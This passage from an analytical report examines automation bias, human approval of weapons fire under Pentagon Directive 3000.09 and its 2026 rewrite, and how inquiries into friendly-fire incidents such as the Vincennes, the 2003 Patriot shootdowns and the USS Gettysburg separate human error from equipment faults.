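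Evidence for **requiring a reason before approval** is mixed. The closest test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. But the 1998 study found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for checking the automation did better. Requiring a reason may therefore change little among professionals, especially if they learn to enter a stock phrase.

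Making people think before they see the advice has clearer effects. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with an AI assistant. Making participants decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced overreliance compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so crews might avoid similar designs on equipment they can switch off or set to a simpler mode.

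Warnings to the user seem weaker still. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive while its driver-assistance system was steering. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and that American regulators opened a new investigation the following April. An American strike on the first day of the Iran war had killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, probably because of outdated data. Palantir changed the system itself, upgrading Maven, the targeting system it makes and the US military uses. Keating writes that the upgrades are designed to make Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target.

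### From the laboratory to a crew with seconds

Most of these experiments gave people time to check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. The remedies differ in how much of that time they use. The captain of USS Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to decide on a ballistic missile, and a prompt that takes five seconds to answer would use between a third and more than half of that. Training with planted errors and a briefing on faulty equipment take no time during the engagement, so they are the better candidates for missile defence. Prompts and written reasons suit slower decisions, such as boarding a ship.

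Automation also fails more often in laboratory studies than in service. An experimenter has an hour or two with each participant and must plant several failures to measure anything, whereas a crew may go months without one. People miss things more often simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Measured rates of omission may therefore understate how often a crew on a long, quiet watch would miss a failure.

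Professionals can cope with false alarms better than students do. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision alerts from actual air traffic control operations in the United States. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded because they were already following the aircraft.

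Air-defence crews can do this only if they have a comparable picture of the traffic. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to the wider air picture, and the watch on the Gettysburg did not know which jets were still in the air. The percentages from student experiments therefore poorly predict how often a particular crew will fail. The direction of the effects is more likely to apply to air-defence crews, since it also appears in pilots and in the incidents themselves. Tests with real crews on their own equipment would be the best guide, and Hawley reports that Patriot crews repeated the mistakes of 2003 in such tests.

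## Rules on who may decide to fire

The main rule for American forces is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and covers the design, testing and use of weapons with automated functions, but not mines or unguided munitions. It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

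### What the directive defines and leaves undefined

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is operator-supervised if an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A Patriot battery is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous system in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous one in semi-automatic mode.

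The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon gives limited protection against mistaken attacks, because the computer may still find, track, identify and rank the targets as long as the operator controls the decision to select one. A crew that approves a shot at something the computer has mislabelled has met that condition. If the battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in semi-automatic mode, its crew had all the control that the definition requires.

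The Pentagon's directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for copying the phrase from the 2012 version and missing a chance to clarify it. The diplomats have a point, since requiring a person to approve every shot would make Phalanx nearly useless against a missile five seconds away. But the vagueness means that a crew cannot tell from the directive whether a glance at a symbol counts as judgment.

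The word "allow" in the same sentence matters as much as "appropriate", because the sentence requires designers to make human judgment possible but does not require operators to exercise it before each shot. A separate clause requires operators and commanders to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### Displays, training and testing

The directive is more specific about equipment, requiring controls that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The controls must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and must review that training so that crews and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions.

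Several of the earlier incidents involved this kind of fault, including the misunderstood firing mode near Karbala in 2003 and the unreliable IFF display on the Gettysburg. The Gettysburg fired at the two jets almost two years after the directive took effect, so a written requirement for good feedback did not guarantee that operators would get it.

The services must also retest software after changing it, and watch for changes in how and where a weapon operates that warrant more testing. The long running times of Patriot batteries in the Gulf in 1991 would have been such a change.

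An autonomous weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or consult the operator. The rules do not set a minimum time that the operator must be given to answer.

The directive defines "failure" broadly, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming and unanticipated situations. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

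### The exemption for sudden or massed attacks

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they are for use against equipment rather than people and protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from "time-critical or saturation attacks". Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot meet these conditions when defending against missiles.

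The exemption covers only the extra senior review. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for human judgment, clear displays, testing and training, and by definition they must have an operator who can stop them. When military need is urgent, the deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons, but the waiver clause does not mention the general requirement for human judgment.

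Missile defence crews have very little time, so it is reasonable to treat their weapons differently. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriot crews of 2003 intended to hit missiles. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon for other purposes, but a crew that sees a jet labelled as a missile has no reason to think approval is needed. The promise that an operator can intervene before "unacceptable" damage is also hard to keep when one interceptor can destroy an aircraft.

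### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The 2023 text is the latest publicly known version, although the Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. It calls for the new directive to respect the chain of command but never mentions human judgment. Correcting a weapon after it has fired would satisfy that definition of control, so human judgment before firing may not be required unless the new directive keeps the old requirement.

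Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). A summary from his office (2026) includes a question about how the new text would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

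The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that Congress must still authorise it.

### The Senate committee's text

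Congress may put some of the rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee tried to make these phrases more specific. The bill would require that operators receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism.

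These requirements are useful for a drone that takes an hour to reach its target, but manual control is of little use to a crew that has only seconds to stop a ballistic missile.

The provisions on records might help more. Weapons would have to store the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators lacked this information after Dhahran and Karbala because the batteries had no working recorders. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include cases where an operator rightly refused to fire. Such cases seldom lead to an inquiry. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

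The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would forbid autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee approved the text, but Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). Several Democrats had introduced separate bills, including Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, but the committee's text mostly follows one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

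### Arguments over what counts as autonomous

A contract dispute brought the Pentagon's definitions to public attention. In January 2026 Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then moved to have it designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

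Directive 3000.09 does not use the term "fully autonomous". A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, but a supervisor can switch it off, so people could disagree about whether a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would cover it.

Tan thinks the existing categories are sound but need clearer boundaries. In one of his examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group", so the drones are semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive is unclear on whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets.

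CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so it probably did not cover the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. The wider definition would extend the rules on displays and training to such tools. It could also subject a lot of ordinary office software to weapons testing, so the Pentagon would need to decide where the chain begins.

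Governments have the same difficulty at the United Nations, where they have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The UN wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Tan wrote in July that the talks had made modest progress but not achieved their main goals, partly because states disagree about definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments meeting in Geneva to resist the Pentagon's position. These accounts predate the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

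An agreement would help operators most by guaranteeing them enough time to decide. The American directive already requires that operators understand the weapon and that those supervising an autonomous weapon can stop it.

### Latvia and Poland, November 2026

In two incidents that month, nobody shot down the intruder, the opposite outcome to the friendly-fire cases. Both incidents concern human authorisation and identification, and neither involved a weapon in automatic mode.

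In the first week of November a drone entered Latvia. The armed forces detected it and sent an interceptor drone, which followed it but did not bring it down. The defence minister, Raivis Melnis, apologised and blamed procedures and perhaps a lack of experience, according to nra.lv's *Melnis atklāj, kāpēc neizdevās notriekt Latvijā ielidojušo dronu* (2026). It took time to make sure that the interceptor would not endanger allied aircraft, which also help to intercept drones over Latvia. At 160 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of the drone that hit Tel Aviv in 2024, an intruder covers 13 kilometres during a five-minute delay.

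Melnis then reviewed the chain of decisions with commanders and removed some of the extra safeguards that Latvia itself had added. The interceptor teams near the border now have more authority to act on what they see, but the command centre can call them off if allied aircraft enter the danger area. This resembles the "command by negation" under which the Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets. Latvia's version should be safer in one respect, because a slow drone gives the centre minutes rather than 40 seconds to object. But it works only if the centre knows where the allied aircraft are and can reach the team. The shorter chain may not solve the whole problem, because the interceptors had arrived only in late September and soldiers were still learning to use them.

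On 20 November, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, three objects crossed into Poland. A Swedish Gripen fighter went after one that the military had provisionally identified as a Kh-101 cruise missile. *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland* (Meier, 2026) cites a Polish general, Ireneusz Nowak. He said that a NATO command centre in Germany had already let pilots decide for themselves whether to fire once they had met certain conditions, including identification. In severe weather the pilot could not identify the object by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical sensors, and did not fire.

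All three objects came down in south-eastern Poland without hurting anyone. This was partly luck, and it does not prove that holding fire was right. But the rule stopped a pilot from shooting at something that nobody had positively identified, as it was meant to, and a similar rule might have saved the Tornado.

Earlier in 2026 Poland had relaxed its procedures to permit some engagements without visual identification if the threat met other identification requirements. Latvia instead reduced the number of people who must agree to a shot. That change would not have helped the Gripen pilot, who was waiting for a clear view of the target rather than for anyone's consent.

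### What a required decision gains and costs

Those who want a person to approve each shot argue that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful. Human Rights Watch calls human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war. A second argument is that a person may notice what the software has missed, as Alpha Battery's officers did in 2003 when they examined the flight data and held fire.

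Critics reply that when there are only seconds to decide, human approval is either a formality or a fatal delay. An operator with 10 seconds and one symbol to look at will usually accept the computer's label, for the reasons suggested by experiments on automation bias. If the operator must also ask a headquarters for permission, as Patriot crews had to late in the 2003 war, the missile may hit before the answer comes. A crew may also fire without permission, as the Iranian crew that shot down Flight PS752 did.

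The disagreement turns largely on two quantities: the share of wrong shots that approval would stop, and the share of real threats that the delay would let through. The Patriot record from 2003 gives a rough idea of how they trade off. Crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, and the two mistakes killed three people. An approval step that stopped half of such mistakes would have saved 1.5 lives on average. It would have cost more than that if:

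9 × (share of missiles let through) × (deaths per missile) > 1.5

The table gives the share at which the step starts to cause more deaths than it prevents. A second column gives the share for an operator who catches only a tenth of the mistakes.

| Average deaths per missile let through | Approval stops half of wrong shots | Approval stops a tenth of wrong shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3.3% |
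| 5 | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 28, as at Dhahran | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Requiring separate approval for each shot at a ballistic missile is hard to justify in a war like that one, which leaves so little room for delay. The requirement is justified if an airliner may be among the targets, because halving the risk to 176 passengers is worth 88 lives, more than three missiles like the one that hit Dhahran would kill.

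An operator with several minutes to decide can telephone an airfield or wait to see whether the track turns, and so stops more wrong shots and loses fewer real targets than one with less time. That favours requiring a human decision for slow drones and for anything near civil air routes. When there are only seconds, people have to make most of the judgments beforehand, by choosing the mode, the area and the criteria for a hostile target. Planners made such a decision in 2003 when they left worldwide missile criteria in the Patriots' computers.

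## How investigations separate technical malfunction from human error

The American investigation found that the Tornado's transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had acted in self-defence. It did not mention the planners who had left criteria covering missiles worldwide in the Patriots' computers, though the RAF's Board of Inquiry faulted those criteria. Careful inquiries can reach different findings because they differ in purpose, in whom they can question, and in the standards they apply to equipment and crew.

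### Command, safety and criminal inquiries

Most public findings on American cases, including those on the Stark, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, come from command investigations. A senior commander appoints an officer, often an admiral or general from another unit, to establish the facts and recommend action. The commander can then use the evidence to reprimand people, remove them from their posts or send them for trial. The armed forces can publish the report, usually after removing names and secrets.

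Witnesses who fear punishment have reason to keep quiet, as the four officers from the Stark did when congressional staff came to Bahrain. Safety investigations are meant to avoid this problem. Their only purpose is to prevent similar incidents, so American investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. Those statements and the investigators' analysis are "privileged", which keeps them out of disciplinary proceedings and public reports. Radar recordings and other factual evidence are not privileged, so a command investigation can use them too.

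A criminal inquiry examines whether a particular person broke the law. American military investigators must tell suspects what offence they are suspected of and that they may stay silent, and a court-martial convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. When the commander of a missile launcher is on trial, a misleading display matters only as a defence or a reason for a lighter sentence. The proceedings may also not be fully public. Iran, for example, did not publicly name the people it indicted over Flight PS752.

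These rules probably skew what outsiders read. Witnesses are most likely to speak candidly about confusing equipment to the safety investigators, whose work is not made public. Newspapers usually get the report that a commander ordered partly to decide whom to discipline.

### Equipment that "performed as designed"

Investigators normally decide whether equipment malfunctioned by comparing it with its specification. *Machine Failing* points out that, on this narrow definition, software fails only if the code does not meet its performance requirements. A display that meets them passes, even if it suits its users badly. Investigators hold the crew to a harsher standard, comparing their actions with the written procedure and with whatever would have prevented the loss. If the equipment passes, human error is the remaining explanation.

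Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed on the Vincennes, but he also asked for better displays. If a malfunction means a failure to perform as designed, even the Patriot failure at Dhahran is debatable. The Army had originally meant Patriot to move every few hours, and the clock error that built up in that time was too small to make it lose a Scud.

Investigators also have to choose which of several necessary conditions to call the cause. The four events in Iran's account of Flight PS752 were all necessary, but so was the decision to keep the airport open. Logic alone doesn't make one of these the real cause, so the choice depends on the investigator's purpose, with a court looking for a person who broke a rule and an engineer looking for the condition that is easiest to change.

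Ding argues that military boards tend to avoid examining the design process because serving operators usually staff them and do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The only evidence for that motive is an interview with the author of a handbook on military accidents. Ding's more concrete evidence is a count of references in the 153-page Vincennes report, which mentions the captain more than 70 times and the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. A report on a decision to fire would name the captain often in any case, and this one did recommend changes to the displays, though it did not cover how they came to be designed that way.

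### HFACS, applied to the Gettysburg

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the American military uses for aviation accidents, is designed to keep investigators from looking only at the operator. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based it on the psychologist James Reason's idea that an accident passes through holes in several layers of defence. Investigators are supposed to look for failures at each of the system's four levels.

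Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws enough facts from the Navy's report on the Gettysburg to fill them all:

| Level | What it covers | On the Gettysburg and in its strike group |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Slips, misjudgements, misperceptions and deliberate rule-breaking | The watch labelled returning jets "unknown". The captain decided to fire. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. |
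| Preconditions | The state of the people, their equipment and their communication | IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, but the watch had an "expectation and false belief" that they worked. |
| Supervision | Planning, oversight and correction of known problems | The strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed. The air-defence brief lacked full approval and did not reach every unit. |
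| Organisational influences | Resources, policy and the priorities of senior commanders | The cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The fleet commander misjudged the accumulated risk. |

HFACS has no rule for weighing one level against another. An analyst may therefore trace the same shootdown to a training schedule or to a captain's bad decision, depending on whether they start from the bottom row or the top. The Navy's investigators had facts at every level but blamed the captain most, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

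How a fault is classified also depends on who classifies it. A faulty IFF set is a precondition to a sailor at a console, but an organisational failure for the office that sent the software to the fleet. A tally of "human" and "technical" causes across many accidents could change considerably if the investigators classified such faults differently. HFACS has a category for buying unsuitable equipment, but no level for the contractor that wrote the software.

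### Four theories, tested on the cases

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents whatever their owners do. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Tight coupling calls for central authority because small mishaps spread quickly, but complexity calls for local decisions by people who understand the equipment, and no organisation can fully have both. Iran centralised authority by requiring launcher crews to wait for permission, the Truman group relied on local judgement through "command by negation", and both approaches failed in the way Perrow would expect.

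This theory best fits the loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala, if Patriot radars working close together did create a missile track that no single radar would have produced. It fits the Dhahran failure badly because engineers already understood the clock fault and had written the correction. It also fits the Tornado shootdown badly because operational tests had already exposed the risk of that mistake. The theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so it is consistent with both the Gettysburg's two shots and the apparent absence of any similar shot by the other American warships in the Red Sea.

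Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" are more hopeful, based partly on the safety records of the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. They argue that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it defers to experienced operators and is determined to learn from failures. Some of the best evidence comes from crews who faced similar situations and did better. The Coontz challenged an Iraqi jet three days before the Stark failed to challenge another, the Sides recognised that Flight 655 was no threat, and Alpha Battery held its fire in 2003. These comparisons are imperfect because the crews that did better were also in less danger or had more time. The Gettysburg's watch did nearly the opposite of what the theory recommends when it reset a failing IFF system five times in an evening and told nobody up the chain of command.

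It seems that a better Army culture could have prevented the Dhahran failure, though Ding thinks it could not. An organisation eager to learn would have asked the crews how long they ran their computers.

A naval collision that Ding also examines is a stronger objection to the theory. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The ship had a new touch-screen steering system. The captain had become used to running it in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions and partly because two other captains had advised it. According to the theory, experienced operators' freedom to work around a procedure is a safeguard. Here the workaround removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled what.

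In Ding's theory, the critical decisions come years earlier. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors finish the requirements, then the design, then the code, and crews try the product only near the end, when changes cost too much. Hawley told Ding that an insect could change the settings on one early Patriot interface by landing on it, and that the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

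This explains the Vincennes's displays well. It probably also explains the button that destroyed an interceptor in 2017, though nobody has published an account of how the button was designed. It does little to explain why the Stark's crew left a gun on standby, or why a soldier interpreting radar data by eye dismissed a drone approaching Tel Aviv. Ding's study covers only American cases, three of them failures. The one success is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team that worked closely with its users repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. That is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but 12 hours is too long for a battery under attack.

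The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned more with blame than with cause. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her account is compatible with any of the other theories.

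The McCain is a fairly good example of Elish's idea. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while those responsible for developing the steering software faced no consequences, according to *Machine Failing*. The weapons cases are more mixed. Investigators blamed software for Dhahran, disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and cleared both the machine and the crew of the Vincennes. The Stark's officers lost their careers, but they had a working radio and several minutes to use it. Elish's idea applies only where the blamed person had little control, so each case requires judging what that person could have done.

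### The substitution test

James Reason popularised a test for judging whether a mistake was particular to the operator who made it. The investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone of similar training and experience, who gets the same information in the same order and under the same pressure. If the replacement would probably have made the same mistake, punishing the operator will achieve little, because the next person in the job is just as likely to make it. If the replacement would probably have acted differently, the investigator has reason to look more closely at the operator, who may still have been ill or badly trained.

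The result of the substitution test depends on when the substitute takes command. A new captain who took over the Gettysburg a minute before the launch might well have fired, while one who took over months earlier might have known not to rely on IFF. Breaking Defense reports that investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information" available to the crew. Some of that information never reached the captain, and the substitution test would leave it out. The Navy's stricter standard is defensible for a captain, whose job includes making sure such information arrives, but it would be unfair to a junior operator.

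Investigators usually rely on their own experience to judge whether another qualified crew would have made the same mistake, and they do so after learning how the event ended. They could instead put ten qualified crews in a simulator with the recorded data and count how many fire. If three do, most crews would have avoided the mistake, which seems to count against the crew that made it. But a navy that put 100 crews in that situation would expect about 30 of them to fire, so the situation needs fixing too, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

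Low error rates can mislead too. Suppose each of 30 equally good warships has a 3% chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft at some point in a campaign. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.97³⁰ = 0.60

An incident like the Gettysburg's would then be more likely than not, even though no crew was worse than the others. The fact that only one American ship is known to have had one is therefore weak evidence that its crew was unusual.

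### The main cases compared

A dash in the table means that no sanction or remedy is publicly known.

| Case and outcome | Failure of override | Official finding | Technical and organisational contributors | Sanction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987: two missiles hit, 37 killed | Did not switch on the gun in time | Human error, chiefly the captain's | Gun's wiring fault and blind zone, silenced alarm | Reprimands that ended careers | Clearer guidance on self-defence |
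| USS Vincennes, 1988: airliner shot down, 290 killed | Acted against correct data, with no machine recommendation to overrule | Stress and distorted information, no culpable conduct | No height on large screens, identification box left on the airfield | One letter of censure, withdrawn | Proposed display changes, team training |
| Dhahran, 1991: Scud not engaged, 28 killed | No practical means | Software problem | Clock error, no restart interval sent to crews | — | Corrected software |
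| Tornado, 2003: two killed | Did not overrule a wrong label | British: several factors. American: transponder failure, self-defence | Broad missile criteria, poor communications | None | IFF checks, better identification software |
| F/A-18, 2003: one killed | Did not overrule a false missile track | Operators mistook a jet for a missile | Possible radar interference, confusing standby arrangement | None | Crews lost authority to fire alone, later training changes |
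| SM-3 test, 2017: interceptor destroyed | Overruled a correct engagement by accident | Interceptor and Aegis ruled out, no final finding published | One label both described the target and aborted the missile | — | — |
| Flight PS752, 2020: 176 killed | Did not question a wrong bearing, fired without permission | Human error | Misaligned launcher, lost message, open airspace | Ten prison sentences | New ICAO rules on independent inquiries |
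| Tel Aviv drone, 2024: one killed | Did not mark a real threat, with no machine label to overrule | Human error | Months of false blips, a second drone on the screen | — | Twice as many radar operators |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024: one jet lost | Did not question missing IFF replies | Captain's decision unreasonable, preventable at several levels | IFF and data-link faults, little joint training | Action taken, details withheld | Aegis repairs, new training |
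| Arad and Dimona, 2026: dozens hurt | None known, interceptors missed | "Statistical event" | Choice of interceptor | — | Changes in how the unit deploys its systems |

The severity of the sanctions does not follow the number of deaths. The Vincennes case involved the most deaths and ended without a lasting reprimand, while the Navy took action against operators on the Gettysburg, where nobody died. Severity does not follow the type of override failure either. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the Iranian launcher crew all accepted false information from their equipment, but the Iranian operator also broke a rule about permission, and a clear violation makes prosecution much easier.

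### When the finding and the remedy disagree

After the McCain collision the Navy first blamed the crew. Its own review then criticised designers who add automation "without considering the effect to operators", and American civil investigators concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. In a Navy survey, crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy announced in August 2019 that it would add physical throttles. The decision to rebuild the controls suggests that untrained or careless sailors were not the whole problem.

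The Gettysburg case has a similar mismatch. The summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentioned no equipment, yet the Navy spent heavily on correcting Aegis. This does not prove the finding wrong, because the spending covered Aegis deficiencies in general, and an accident can expose faults that did little to cause it. Still, because a remedy costs far more than a press release, it is useful evidence of what an armed force's engineers believe.

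The findings on the Vincennes and the Tel Aviv drone also did not match their remedies. At Dhahran, the finding and the remedy both concerned software, but neither mentioned the missing restart instruction, so a match between the two does not show that the finding is complete.

### Kuwait and the Hessen: two early explanations

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, a term that can cover fighters on patrol as well as missile batteries. The next day, people familiar with the case said that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces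 Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested an attack from behind with a small heat-seeking missile. Video appeared to show one jet without its tail fins.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published two days after that report, mentioned the suspected Kuwaiti jet but said the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot. It raised the possibility that software had failed to recognise the F-15s. If a pilot fired, Patriot's target identification played no part in the loss, though a pilot can also skip or misread an IFF check. The article acknowledged that the cause might never become public, which was a good reason not to draw a lesson about AI from the incident. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in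 Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without explaining how the incident happened, and no final report was public by early December.

In *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Slayton (2026) reports only a preliminary assessment of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" for the F-16 lost near the strait on 4 December 2026, and says the full investigation is still open.

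The German case shows that a technical finding can be correct but address the less important question. In February 2024 the frigate Hessen had just joined a European Union mission in the Red Sea when its crew detected an unknown drone. They asked nearby allies about it and got no identification, so they fired two SM-2 missiles, both of which missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reported that the target was an American MQ-9 Reaper flying with its transponder off. A German parliamentary briefing dates the incident to 24 February, but an American official gave the date as the 27th.

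The briefing quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire* attributed the misses to a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems and said the crew had quickly corrected it. This is believable, because another type of missile also failed against a hostile drone soon afterwards, before the ship's gun shot the drone down. But the radar error explains why the missiles missed the Reaper, not why the frigate fired at a friendly drone. Correcting the error that had saved the Reaper made the frigate more dangerous to the next unidentified friendly drone.

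A separate question is why the allies could not identify the drone. The German mission worked outside the command and communications structure of the American-led operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. marineforum suggests that the American office concerned may not have known about the flight, or that the drone was working for another agency. It adds that American ships in some operations do not share their data-link picture with allies outside a small intelligence-sharing group. American and EU officials began a joint review, but no final report is publicly known.

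### What stays out of the public record

Most of the official findings in the table come from the armed force involved or its government. Such inquiries can be frank, as when the American fleet commander accepted part of the blame for the Gettysburg and the RAF's Board criticised the RAF's own procedures. But the force or its government sets the scope. Iran's final report on PS752, for example, left military matters to the armed forces. Outsiders such as Congress's auditors and the Canadian forensic team asked wider questions but had less access.

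According to Air Force Times, redactions remove many of the conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg report, although its lead investigator recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands. Sailors may therefore learn more from it than the public can. The Patriot units at Dhahran and near Karbala had no recordings for investigators to use.

The largest gap concerns decisions that turned out well. Suppose operators override their systems 100 times and are right in 95 of them. Suppose also that every wrong override leads to a public inquiry, while only one right override in 100 ever becomes known. The share of publicly known overrides that were wrong is then:

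5 ÷ (5 + 0.95) = 0.84

If operators were wrong in only 5% of the cases where they overruled the machine, public accounts could still make the figure look like 84%. The real numbers are unknown, but correct overrides are clearly underreported. Petrov's story became widely known only a decade later, and Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire in 2003 became public through a television reporter's unnamed sources. Correct decisions to trust an automated system go unnoticed just as easily, since nobody opens an inquiry when the defence shoots down a missile.
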